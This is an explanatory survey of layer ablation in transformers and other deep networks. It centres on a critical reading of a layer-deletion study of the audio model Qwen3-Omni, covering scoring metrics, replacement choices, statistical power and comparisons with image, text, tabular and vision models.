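# Layer ablation as a map of functional stages in deep networks

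## What does it mean to delete a layer?

Layer ablation is a way of studying a trained neural network by deleting one layer, running the network without it, and measuring what it can no longer do. A deep network consists of many layers in sequence, each working on the output of the layers before it. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until the whole network performs well, and any division of labour between early, middle and late layers develops during that process rather than by design. To look for that division, a researcher can delete the first layer, test the network, restore the layer, and then do the same for each later layer in turn. Plotting the loss in performance against depth gives a rough map of what the layers do.

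Layer ablation takes little compute because it needs no retraining. It also leaves the weights unchanged, so one copy of the network serves for the whole sweep. Interpreting the map is harder, because its meaning depends on what exactly the deletion removes, what the next layer receives instead, and how the researcher scores the result.

### The residual stream and the identity skip

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) and passes the vectors through the layers. After the last layer, a read-out gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

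Sound can enter a model the same way. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3-Omni, a model that answers questions about audio clips. An encoder places features of the sound at their own token positions, before the written question. A stack of 48 layers then processes the sound and text together, using 2,048 numbers to represent each position.

A transformer layer, or block, has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, usually called the MLP, which works on each position separately. Some transformers run the two in sequence and others run them in parallel, but in both cases the layer adds its output to the vector it received. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). At any depth, it is the sum of the original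 token vector and everything the layers so far have added. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

Write h_l for the stream as it enters layer l, and g_l(h_l) for what the layer computes from it. The layer's whole effect is then an addition:

h_(l+1) = h_l + g_l(h_l)

Deleting layer l drops the second term:

h_(l+1) = h_l

Deleting a layer means replacing it with an identity skip, so the next layer receives exactly what the deleted layer received. This works because the residual stream has the same width at every layer and there is a path around each one. A network without skip connections lacks that path.

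Deleting a layer removes the term it adds to the stream and also changes the stream from which every later layer computes its own addition. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured this effect directly. They ran the same prompt with and without one layer and compared what each later layer added in the two runs. The damage from a deletion therefore combines the loss of the layer's own contribution to the answer with the loss of what later layers would have built on its output.

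Researchers also differ in how much they remove. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) skipped whole layers, including the feed-forward part, in one small model. In another, whose blocks run two mechanisms side by side, they silenced one mechanism and left the rest of the block running. They warn against comparing the size of the damage across the two models as if the interventions were identical.

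### Scoring the damage

The deletion effect of a layer is how much the intact network's score drops when that layer is bypassed, or how much it rises on measures where higher is worse. A critical layer is one whose deletion alone destroys most of the measured performance. The interior layers are those between the first one or two and the last one or two.

Four scores recur in this literature:

- Task accuracy is the share of questions that the network answers correctly.
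- Agreement with the intact model's top prediction is the share of positions at which the most probable next token stays the same, right or wrong. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, call it relative accuracy.
- Perplexity measures how badly the true text surprises the network. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to hesitating between eight equally likely tokens.
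- KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. With p for the intact network's probabilities and q for those after the deletion, it is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible next tokens, and it is zero only if nothing has changed.

Accuracy and perplexity compare the ablated network's output with the ground truth, while agreement and KL divergence compare it with the intact network's output. Comparing with the intact network is suited to explaining what a network does, including its mistakes. Li and Janson (2024) choose this comparison for that reason in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*.

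The scores can give different results for a single prediction. Suppose the intact network gives the right word a probability of 90% and one wrong word 10%, and that bypassing a layer changes this to 60% and 40%. Accuracy and agreement do not change, because the right word is still the most probable, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would see no effect. But perplexity on that word rises from 1.11 to 1.67, and the KL divergence is 0.23 nats (natural-log units).

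This is Heimersheim and Nanda's main complaint about accuracy and other all-or-nothing scores in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). If many components each contribute a little, accuracy can make an important one look unimportant because removing it crosses no threshold, or make one contributor among many look decisive merely because it tipped the result. They recommend continuous scores for exploratory work, and prefer the difference between the right answer's logit and a wrong answer's. KL divergence has the opposite weakness because it counts every change in the output, including improvements and changes irrelevant to the task.

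Borobia and colleagues removed all the layers of one type at once from a small Qwen model and, separately, all the layers of the other type. Both removals left accuracy on a four-way multiple-choice test at about the level of guessing, but perplexity rose 82-fold in one case and about 35,200-fold in the other.

### What takes the layer's place

A transformer has no "off" value for a component's output, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, so an ablation has to replace the output with another value. Three replacements are common.

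The first is zero. Setting a whole layer's addition to zero in a residual network is the same as the identity skip, since h_l plus zero is h_l. This removes everything the layer would have added, including any part of its output that is the same for every input. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, note that a network may rely on such a constant part as a fixed offset. Removing it can give later layers inputs outside the range they received in training. The score then drops sharply, even though the constant carried no information about the input.

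Replacing the layer's output with its average over many inputs avoids this, because it keeps the constant part and removes only what varies from one input to the next. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) counts this as an advantage because a researcher interested in one narrow task can leave general grammar processing in place. But the method also understates the importance of a layer that does the same thing on every input.

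The remaining choice is to replace the layer's output with its output on another input, drawn at random, which researchers call resampling. This also removes what the layer computed about the current input, and the replacement is at least a value the layer really produces. But it brings in details of the other input. If one layer's output on a prompt about the Colosseum is replaced with its output on a prompt about the Louvre, the later layers receive a contradictory mixture of the two.

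Li and Janson call the two kinds of harm deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that the later layers needed, while spoofing inserts information that is false or conflicts with the rest of the stream. Only deletion shows what the component was for. To find out how much of the damage usually measured comes from spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement for each component that does the least damage, and compared that minimum with the damage from the standard replacements. They tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, on completing sentences with the right person's name. For the median component, the minimum was 11% of the damage from zero replacement, 33% of that from using the average, and 18% of that from resampling.

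Those components were attention heads and MLPs, smaller than whole layers, and the task was narrow, so the percentages may not apply to whole layers or other tasks, but the lesson for reading a map probably does. A large drop in performance under an identity skip may greatly overstate how much information the layer supplied. A drop near zero is harder to dismiss as an artefact of the method, because if even a crude replacement does no harm, the network did not need that layer's addition to reach that score on those inputs.

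How much the choice of replacement matters also depends on the experiment. When *Through the Looking Glass* removed the few components that a prediction depended on, the three replacements gave results within seven points of each other. When it kept those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values. The higher rate with zeros is misleading, because zeroing also removed the components that had been pushing against the prediction.

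Any replacement shifts the stream. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, raise the further possibility that the network is fragile to every shift of that size at that depth, whatever the component had computed. Their control adds the same shift with its coordinates shuffled. If the shuffled shift does as much damage as the real one, the damage shows where the network is sensitive but little about what the component contributed.

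### Reading and patching

Two other techniques often accompany deletion. One is the logit lens, which applies the network's final read-out to the stream at an intermediate layer to see which words already score highest there. Belrose and colleagues show that this amounts to setting every later layer's additions to zero, and they found it unreliable on several models. The lens also doesn't show whether later layers use the words it reads from the stream.

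Activation patching tests whether a network uses particular internal values. The experimenter copies those values from a run on one input into a run on another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, values from "The Louvre is in" are copied into a run on "The Colosseum is in" to see whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Copying values from a clean run into a corrupted one shows which are enough to restore the answer. Patching corrupted values into a clean run instead shows which values are necessary for the answer, as deletion does.

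### Three functions and how each would fail

An audio model will miss a question if it cannot make out the sound, cannot recall the relevant fact, or cannot put a known answer into words. A fall in accuracy doesn't show which of these abilities was lost, so Fan and colleagues tracked the three separately while deleting layers. In one test, they played a clip narrating the assassination of John F. Kennedy and asked which US city it took place in.

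Input reading turns raw input into a form that later layers can use. If deleting a layer destroyed this step, the model would no longer represent the event, and the logit lens would no longer show "assassination" at the audio positions.

Retrieval brings the answer, or the fact it depends on, into the residual stream. If only retrieval failed, "assassination" could still be read from the stream, but "Dallas" would not appear anywhere in it. The model might well name some other city in a well-formed reply.

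Output delivery turns the information in the stream into a valid answer. Without it, both "assassination" and "Dallas" would still be readable inside the network, but the reply would be garbled or not an answer at all.

The functions depend on one another, which complicates the diagnosis. A model that cannot make out the clip will usually have nothing to retrieve from, unless it can get the answer another way, such as from a printed list of options. The tests for input reading and retrieval also both rely on the logit lens, so they can miss a concept that is present in a form the lens doesn't detect.

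### A network of three layers

A toy network shows how to read an ablation map. Layer 1 detects something in the input and writes a feature into the residual stream. Layers 2 and 3 each add 2 points to the right answer if the feature is present. The wrong answer starts with 1 point. The network picks the answer with more points, and softmax turns the points into probabilities.

| Layer deleted | Right answer | Wrong answer | Network picks | Probability of right answer | KL divergence |
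|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | Right | 95% | 0 |
| Layer 1 | 0 | 1 | Wrong | 27% | 1.07 |
| Layer 2 | 2 | 1 | Right | 73% | 0.17 |
| Layer 3 | 2 | 1 | Right | 73% | 0.17 |

Deleting layer 1 eliminates the network's accuracy, while deleting either layer 2 or layer 3 has no effect on it, so a map scored by accuracy marks layer 1 as critical. But layer 1 itself adds no points to the right answer. All 4 points come from layers 2 and 3, which add nothing when the feature is missing, and the map attributes that loss to layer 1.

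The two zeros are just as easy to misread, because layers 2 and 3 both contribute to the intact network's output. Deleting either one shifts the probabilities, which KL divergence measures, but accuracy stays the same because the correct answer still leads by 2 points to 1. A zero means that the network can get this answer right without that one layer. Testing whether it can do so without both requires joint deletion, which bypasses two or more layers in the same run.

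In the same network, the wrong answer leads by 1 to 0 after layer 1, and the right answer leads by 2 to 1 after layer 2. The logit lens would therefore show the right answer emerging at layer 2, even though deleting that layer doesn't reduce accuracy.

The scores also depend on what replaces the layer's output. Suppose half of all inputs contain the feature, so layer 2 adds 1 point on average. Replacing its output with that average leaves the right answer with 3 points, compared with 2 under the identity skip. Resampling can cause errors that the skip cannot. Suppose an input lacks the feature and the answer with 1 point is correct. If layer 2's output comes from an input that has the feature, the other answer wrongly gains 2 points, and the network makes a mistake that it would not have made with layer 2 deleted.

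## Which layers does an audio model need to hear, recall and answer?

In August 2026, Fan and colleagues published a deletion map of the Thinker, Qwen3-Omni's stack of 48 layers, numbered L0 to L47. In the version they used, the feed-forward part of each layer consists of many sub-networks, called experts, and a router selects a few for each token. They left the audio encoder, which comes before L0, intact.

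Fan and colleagues took their core clips from *MMAU* (Sakshi, Tyagi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about speech, music and other sounds. Experts wrote the questions and answers, and GPT-4 supplied additional options. The clips last about ten seconds on average. Fan and colleagues selected 140 of them, leaving out counting questions and keeping only questions whose answer begins with a token that distinguishes it from the other options. The deletion test uses only 40 clips. Fan and colleagues do not say how they chose these or how many the intact model got right.

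### Forty clips, one deletion at a time

Fan and colleagues bypassed each layer in turn and scored the model on the 40 clips. Bypassing L0 lowered the score by 65 points, while bypassing any one interior layer lowered it by no more than 10.

They also averaged the results over three bands of layers, which they borrowed from Gurnee and colleagues' work on text models: sensory (L0 to L16), workspace (L17 to L38) and motor (L39 to L47). Excluding L0, the averages were -0.2, +0.7 and +1.0 points. Fan and colleagues take this to mean that no single interior layer carries the answer, and that the network compensates for whichever one is missing.

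With 40 clips, each answer counts for 2.5 points of accuracy. Deleting L0 lowers accuracy by 65 points, a net loss of 26 right answers, and a 10-point drop is a net loss of four. The losses are net because a deletion can also turn a wrong answer into a right one.

Both runs use the same clips, so a paired test is appropriate. It uses only the clips that only the intact model or only the ablated model gets right. If the deletion made no difference, each of these clips would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. Under that assumption, the p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed, in either direction. For four losses and no gains, it is 2 × (1/2)^4, or 0.125.

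| Answers lost | Answers gained | Cost in points | Exact two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0 | 15 | 0.03 |
| 33 | 7 | 65 | 0.00004 |

Even the least favourable split that could produce a 65-point drop with 40 clips, shown in the last row, is overwhelming evidence that L0 matters.

The test is weak for the interior layers. A 10-point drop in accuracy misses the usual 0.05 significance threshold even with the most favourable split, and the smallest drop that could reach it is 15 points. Correcting for testing 48 layers raises that minimum to about 27.5 points. An interior layer could therefore make a real contribution to accuracy and go undetected in this experiment.

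Deleting a layer could also lower accuracy on other clips by more than the measured maximum of 10 points. If a deletion turns four of 40 answers from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, the 95% confidence interval for the share of answers lost runs from about 3% to 24%. If it changes no answers, the upper limit is still about 9%.

The band averages are firmer, because each combines hundreds of answers. The 16 sensory layers after L0 were each deleted on 40 clips, which makes 640 answers, and an average of 0.2 points is a net difference of about one answer in all of them.<br>

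The 640 tests reuse the same 40 clips, so they are not independent. Still, the averages are good evidence that deleting a typical interior layer has little effect on accuracy on these clips. They can't rule out a moderate drop in accuracy from deleting one particular layer.

Some of the small differences may be noise rather than effects of the deletions. Fan and colleagues note that single-clip answers are noisy because the model computes with low-precision numbers, and a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different expert, so they average over clips. They don't report a baseline from running the intact model several times on the same 40 clips, which would show how many answers change without any deletion.

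### Did deleting L0 remove only the hearing?

Fan and colleagues say the Thinker reads in the audio at L0. If L0 did nothing else, deleting it should do about as much damage as removing the audio.

In *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same model with and without audio. Qwen3-Omni answered 77.4% of 1,000 MMAU questions correctly with the audio and 56.6% without it, where guessing would give 25%. The wording of many questions reveals the answer. For example, one asks for the source of a "moo" sound.

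Losing the sound therefore lowers accuracy by about 21 points on typical MMAU questions, a third of the drop from deleting L0. Even if the intact model had answered correctly on all 40 clips, deleting L0 would have left it at 35%, far below the 56.6% it reaches without audio. If it started from 77.4%, it would have ended at about 12%, worse than guessing. In *Speech Block Influence*, Yao, Huynh and colleagues (2026) remove layers from three other speech models and treat accuracy below 25% on four-way questions as a sign that a model has stopped giving valid answers.

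The hearing interpretation could still hold, but only if nearly all of the 40 clips were ones the model could not answer without listening, and it got 90% of them right. A model that had lost only its hearing would then guess, score 25% and lose exactly 65 points. But such a set would need careful selection. Foo and colleagues found that, averaged over eight models, only 29% of MMAU questions were ones that a model answered correctly with the audio and missed without it.

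L0 also processes the written question and the options. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) states that the language model started from the weights of Qwen3, a text model, so its first layer processed text before it ever received sound. A text-only control would show how much of the 65 points comes from damage to text processing. Fan and colleagues report no such control for the deletion test, but they could have checked this directly by deleting L0 in another of their experiments. In that experiment, they replaced the audio of each clip with the model's own written caption, and the model scored only 7.6 points lower over 1,000 clips.

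The nearest substitute comes from text models of the same family. In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) bypassed the layers of Qwen3-8B one at a time and measured the rise in its loss, the error that training minimises. Bypassing the first layer caused a sharp spike in loss there too, with no audio involved. Qwen3-8B is smaller than the Thinker and has no experts, so the spike may be a different size in the Thinker.

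Yao and colleagues provide indirect support from speech models. They scored each layer by how much it changes the direction of the vectors at the text positions, once with speech in the input and once with a transcript in its place. The two rankings of layers were almost the same, with a rank correlation of at least 0.93 in all three models. The score doesn't measure the damage caused by deleting a layer, but the result suggests that a layer's relative importance in such models depends little on whether the input is speech or text.

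Together, these results make it likely that much of the 65-point drop is unrelated to processing sound. A better test would bypass L0 at the audio positions but not at the text positions.

Fan and colleagues' map of the Thinker also leaves out part of the hearing process, and perhaps the start of retrieval, because it covers only the 48 layers they deleted. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) used activation patching to trace spoken facts through audio models and found strong effects in the middle-to-late layers of the encoder, before the language model receives anything.

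### Three functions on one clip

Fan and colleagues tested input reading, retrieval and output delivery separately on the Kennedy clip. The table shows the results in that order, alongside those of the accuracy test.

| Layer deleted | Accuracy over 40 clips | Event forms from the sound | Answer surfaces | Valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Falls 65 points | No | Yes | Yes |
| L1 | Not critical | No | Yes | Yes |
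| L2 to L46 | Falls 10 points at most | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| L47 | Not critical | Yes | Yes | No |

Fan and colleagues conclude that the model takes in the sound at L0 and L1, holds and recalls the answer across the interior layers, and outputs it at L47. They also conclude that only the layers at the two ends are irreplaceable.

This three-way split rests on a single clip, and the paper describes the model's single-clip answers as noisy. It also calls the clip a partial case. When the model was asked to transcribe it, the transcript included "the assassination of President John F.", so the words largely gave away the event. This matters little for a test of input reading, since making out spoken words is part of hearing. But the test doesn't show whether the model can recognise an event from non-speech sounds, which make up most of the paper's 140-clip set.

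The two tests agree only about L0. Deleting L1 stops "assassination" from forming, yet L1 does not stand out in the accuracy test. The model may answer many of the 40 questions without a clear representation of the sound, or the representation may survive in a form that the logit lens does not detect. Fan and colleagues warn that the lens is a simple proxy and that its readings are noisy in early layers. Deleting a layer at the start of the network may make them noisier, because every later layer receives unfamiliar input.

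The disagreement about L47 is harder to explain. If deleting L47 left the model unable to give a valid answer on any clip, accuracy should collapse. There is no separate 40-clip figure for L47, but the band average limits how large the drop could be. Deleting one of the nine motor layers lowers accuracy by one point on average, so the nine drops total about nine points. For deleting L47 to lower accuracy by 65 points, as deleting L0 does, deleting each of the other eight would have to raise it by about seven points on average.

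One possible explanation is that the accuracy test compares the model's scores for the four options, in which case a network without L47 could still rank the right option highest while producing garbled text. Fan and colleagues do not describe the scoring in enough detail to tell. Another possibility is that the Kennedy clip is unusual. Yao and colleagues find that the last layer changes its input a great deal in all three of their speech models, which fits a special role for that layer but does not show what the role is.

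### Was "Dallas" recalled or copied?

The retrieval result is the weakest of the three because "Dallas" is one of the printed options. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the answer on this clip "is read from the printed option". Whichever layer they delete, the word remains in the prompt, so the network can output it without recalling where Kennedy died.

With L0 deleted, the model no longer forms the event from the sound, but the answer still appears. If the model were recalling "Dallas" from what it had heard, losing the event should usually have removed the answer too. The retrieval test was more likely detecting the option.

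The sound evidently changes how Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, two related models, represent the written answer options. Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Audio Grounding and Answer Selection in Audio LLMs*, blocked attention between chosen groups of tokens in both models. When they stopped the answer options from attending to the audio, the probability of the right answer fell, most strongly around layers 8 to 12 of 32 in Qwen2-Audio and layers 10 to 16 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Omni.

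"Dallas" might appear in the stream because it is in the prompt, because the model used the sound to pick it from the options, or because the model recalled a fact. Its presence alone doesn't show which explanation is right. It would help to check whether "Dallas" still ranks above the other three cities after each deletion, and whether it loses that lead when a different clip replaces the original.

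Fan and colleagues have a better clip for studying retrieval. The question in it is which president was forced to resign, and the model transcribes it only as a garbled fragment. But the logit lens ranks "water" and "gate" first at neighbouring audio positions, along with "scandal", "president" and eventually "Nixon".

"Nixon" is also a printed option, but the model cannot have copied it from there into the audio positions, because each position can draw only on earlier ones and the audio comes before the question and its options. Fan and colleagues concede that a failed transcription does not prove that the words were never spoken, so the model may have heard some of them. Repeating the deletions on this clip would still be a much stronger test of retrieval, but Fan and colleagues report the three-way split only for Kennedy.

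Fan and colleagues examined 87 trivia questions that the model answered correctly from text but incorrectly from speech. The right answer appeared in the middle layers in 83% of the text runs and 62% of the speech runs. In some speech runs it ranked first, but the spoken output still garbled it. These results give some independent reason to separate retrieval from delivery, since a model can have the answer available and fail to deliver it. However, Fan and colleagues consider the failures too mixed to reveal a clear mechanism.

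### When the sound begins to favour an answer

The deletions are one part of a larger study of what the logit lens can decode at the audio positions. To separate the influence of the sound from that of the text, Fan and colleagues kept the question and options the same and gave the model the real clip, another clip of the same category, or silence. The lens's answer was the option whose first token ranked highest at any audio position.

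The table gives the accuracy of those readings, balanced so that favouring one option brings no advantage. Its last column shows the results of a separate patching experiment.

| Band | Real clip | Silence | Other clip | Answers restored by patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory | 41.0% | 38.0% | 31.8% | 10 of 10 |
| Workspace | 40.0% | 21.8% | 32.2% | 9 of 10 |
| Motor | 48.9% | 34.7% | 26.3% | 0 of 10 |

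In the sensory band, the real clip scored barely higher than silence (p = 0.78). In the workspace band it scored 18 points higher, a difference that would very rarely arise by chance. Silent inputs occupy fewer audio positions, so there are fewer positions where the lens could detect the right word, and comparing the real clip with another clip is fairer. In that comparison, the real clip scored about 8 points higher in the workspace band (p = 0.015) and 23 points higher in the motor band.

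In a layer-by-layer analysis, the gap between real audio and silence becomes significant at about 12% of the network's depth, or roughly the sixth layer. Deleting either L0 or L1 may stop the event from forming, but in the intact network several more layers pass before the sound measurably shifts the model toward the right answer. The first two layers therefore seem to be a necessary first part of reading the input, rather than all of it.

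Fan and colleagues also checked that the lens was not just finding common words. On ten clips, the right concept appeared in 1% to 34% of the workspace readings, while unrelated words such as "banana" and "umbrella" appeared in 0.12%. However, the concept was readable at only 4% to 30% of the audio positions, including 5 of 34 on the Kennedy clip.

They call the study qualitative and describe its numbers as controls rather than benchmark scores. Their evidence comes from a small set of clips, mostly of non-speech sounds, and from one family of models. They repeated the comparison of real audio with silence on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a 28-layer model that is not a mixture of experts, and found the same difference between the sensory and workspace bands. They report no layer-deletion results for that model.

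### Putting the sound back

Fan and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the model uses the information the lens decodes. They took ten clips that the model answered correctly with the audio but incorrectly when the audio features were set to zero. Then they copied the stream at the audio positions from the run with audio into the run without it, one band of layers at a time.

Patching the sensory band restored all ten answers and closed 95.7% of the gap in logits between the two runs. Patching the workspace band restored nine and closed 89.1%. Patching the motor band restored none and closed 4.8%.

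The perfect score for the sensory band tells us little about which layers perform the crucial step, because patching the early layers is almost the same as playing the clip again. The audio positions are unaffected by the text that follows them, so once the patch restores their values, they develop just as they did in the run with audio. Every later layer can then process the sound as usual, and the model would recover the answer whether the crucial step took place at L5 or at L35.

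When only the workspace band has the sound, nine of the ten answers return, even though the text positions have already gone through L0 to L16 without it. The text positions can therefore still get the information needed for the answer from L17 onwards. When only the layers from L39 onwards have the sound, no answers return. Ten clips give only rough figures, and a result of 0 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31%. Still, the large contrast between nine and none suggests that the audio positions pass on what the answer requires before the last fifth of the network.

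A further patch supports this. When Fan and colleagues restored the text positions in the workspace band instead of the audio positions, nine of the ten answers also came back. By that band, the text positions held enough of the sound's content to produce the answer.

Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026), in *From Senses to Decisions*, found a similar handover in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, tested on videos with sound. Information passes from the sound and images to the question tokens in the middle layers, and from there to the last token, where the answer forms. When they stopped all text tokens in layer 31 and later from attending to the sound and images, accuracy barely changed, from 42.2% to 42.5%.

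In *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, Chen, Huang and Lee (2026) found what looks like the opposite. In Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, restoring the early layers did almost nothing, while restoring the late ones, from about layer 18, brought the answer back. But they patched the text positions, which hold little of the sound's content until the handover, whereas patches at the audio positions work before it. The depth of the handover varies between models, and in Voxtral, another speech model, patches at the text positions became effective much earlier.

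The reply forms at the text positions, which the motor-band patch did not alter. The patch's failure is therefore not evidence that the late layers are idle or that L47 does not deliver the answer.

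## What does deleting one layer at a time show in other networks?

In Fan and colleagues' map of the Thinker, deleting the first layer ruins accuracy, while deleting any interior layer barely changes it. Researchers have run similar tests on image classifiers, text models and models for tabular data. Comparing the results shows how much of the Thinker's map is specific to audio or to that one model.

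### Image classifiers with and without skip connections

Veit, Wilber and Belongie ran this experiment before the transformer was introduced. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), they compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One was a 15-layer VGG, an older design in which each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. The other was a 110-layer residual network, with its layers grouped into 54 blocks and a skip connection around each block. They gave all the VGG layers the same width so that the two neighbours of a deleted layer would still fit together.

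Deleting any one layer of VGG reduced accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. In the residual network, deleting most blocks made no noticeable difference. The exceptions were the few blocks that downsample, or reduce the resolution of the network's representation of the image. Deleting one of those did modest damage, even though Veit and colleagues kept the part of the skip connection that does the shrinking. A 200-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, gave similar results, and deleting its downsampling blocks also did more damage than deleting others.

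The two CIFAR-10 networks also differ in depth, so deleting one of VGG's 15 layers removes a larger share of the network than deleting one of the residual network's 54 blocks. But depth alone hardly explains why every deletion in VGG left it no better than guessing. Training doesn't explain the residual network's tolerance either, because Veit and colleagues used none of the methods that skip random layers so that a network learns to work without them. With ten blocks deleted, the residual network still classified about 80% of the images correctly.

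### Text models

Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment on a transformer in 2023 and were, as far as they knew, the first to do so. They used Pythia 6.9B, a text model with 6.9 billion parameters and 32 layers. They replaced each layer in turn with an identity skip and measured the loss on held-out text from the Pile, the collection of documents Pythia was trained on. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer, including the last, barely raised perplexity.

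Belrose and colleagues suggest that the first layer may be an exception in deep networks generally, because they read Veit and colleagues as having found the same thing. But Veit and colleagues name only the downsampling blocks as exceptions in their text, so their residual networks are weak support for the idea.

Much broader support comes from the 2025 version of Lad and colleagues' paper, which covers 16 models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5). They have 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12 to 48 layers. When an interior layer was deleted, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions on a million tokens from the Pile.

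At the lower end of that range, 72% agreement, deleting one layer changed more than a quarter of the model's next-word choices. Agreement is a strict measure, however, because it falls even when the model switches between two equally reasonable continuations. A multiple-choice test like the one used for the Thinker would miss most such changes.

Deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every model, regardless of size or family. The model spread its next-word probability thinly over a great many words instead of concentrating it on one.

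Results for the last layer were less consistent. Deleting it also generally caused a severe drop in performance on common benchmarks. But when Lad and colleagues swapped the last two layers, some models failed about as badly as they did without their first layer, while the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

Belrose and colleagues found the last layer of Pythia 6.9B almost dispensable, but Lad and colleagues tested the same model and count the final layers among the most sensitive. The choice of score may explain part of this difference. Belrose and colleagues measured loss, and an increase that looks imperceptible next to the one from deleting the first layer may still be real. A deletion can also change many individual predictions without making them much worse on average.

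### Models that replace some or all of the attention

Attention requires a lot of computation on long texts, so some newer models use lighter mechanisms that keep a fixed-size running summary of earlier text. Borobia and colleagues deleted one layer at a time from Qwen3.5-0.8B. Of its 24 layers, six use full attention and 18 use linear attention, which is one of these lighter mechanisms. They scored each deletion by the average drop in accuracy on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and ARC-Challenge.

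Deleting layer 15, an interior layer and one of the six with full attention, did the most damage. Deleting layer 0 did the second most. Two other full-attention layers, 3 and 7, also mattered more than most, and late layers generally mattered less.

Layer 0 looks far more important when measured by perplexity. Borobia and colleagues ran five trials, each removing six randomly chosen layers together. The four trials that kept layer 0 had an average perplexity of about 350, compared with 7.6 for the intact model. The trial that removed layer 0 had a perplexity of 204,370. The trials also differed in which other layers they removed, so layer 0 may not account for the whole gap, but it is the most likely main cause.

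Their second model, Falcon-H1-0.5B, has 36 blocks that run attention side by side with a state-space mechanism, another kind of running summary. Silencing the state-space part of the first block did more damage than silencing either part of any other block. Silencing the state-space parts throughout the first third of the network lowered MMLU accuracy by 31 points, compared with 3 points for the last third.

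Mamba has no attention. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) deleted the 48 layers of a 370-million-parameter version one at a time. They tested whether the model could complete a sentence with the right name. For example, after reading about three friends, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, the model had to complete a sentence saying who Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to, and the right name was "Lucas". The score was the probability of the right name when the model chose among four names. The intact model scored 83%, and guessing would give 25%.

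Layers 0 and 39 proved indispensable. Layer 39 is more than four-fifths of the way through the network. Resampling the layers' inputs pointed to the same two layers. Other experiments by Ensign and Garriga-Alonso suggest that layer 39 gathers information about the names and moves it to the last position, where the model produces its answer.

Most of the remaining layers were dispensable for this task, even in combination. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso repeatedly removed whichever layer reduced accuracy least, and accuracy didn't fall much until about half of the layers were gone. They found the same in GPT-2 small. These results cover only one kind of sentence, though, and layer 39 may matter much less for text that doesn't require the model to carry names forward.

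### Models that read tables

A tabular foundation model takes a table in which only some rows have labels and predicts the missing labels without further training. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) deleted one layer at a time from six such models and tested them on 49 tasks with two possible labels. They scored the models by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

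Skipping an early layer did the most damage, while skipping a middle or late layer did little or none. Balef and colleagues note that the last layer matters less in these models than in language models. They also tried running a layer twice, which slightly improved the predictions of two models, TabPFN(v1) and LimiX-16M, for some layers. A second pass would help if the layer makes a small correction that is worth repeating.

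Deleting early layers harmed two of the six models, TabICL and LimiX-2M, less than the others. Both process the table extensively before the first layer in the sweep, which may leave less processing for that layer. LimiX-16M, from the same developers as LimiX-2M, lacks this extra step and depends more on its first few layers.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats them much as a text model treats tokens. Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, separately removed attention parts, MLP parts and whole blocks from several of these models, and tested four of them on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They ranked the parts by how much each changed the direction of its input and removed them in that order, starting with those that changed it least, rather than trying every block in turn.

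Removing one of ViT-Base's 12 blocks lowered its accuracy by 7 points, and removing four lowered it from 80.3% to 3.3%. This is far more damage than the text models' results would suggest, especially since these blocks were ranked the safest to remove. DINOv2-Giant, which has 40 blocks, kept 98.4% of its accuracy after losing ten.

Depth is part of the explanation, since each block is a smaller share of a deeper network. Training also matters. DeiT-Base has the same architecture as ViT-Base but was trained differently, and it collapsed after about twice as many removals.

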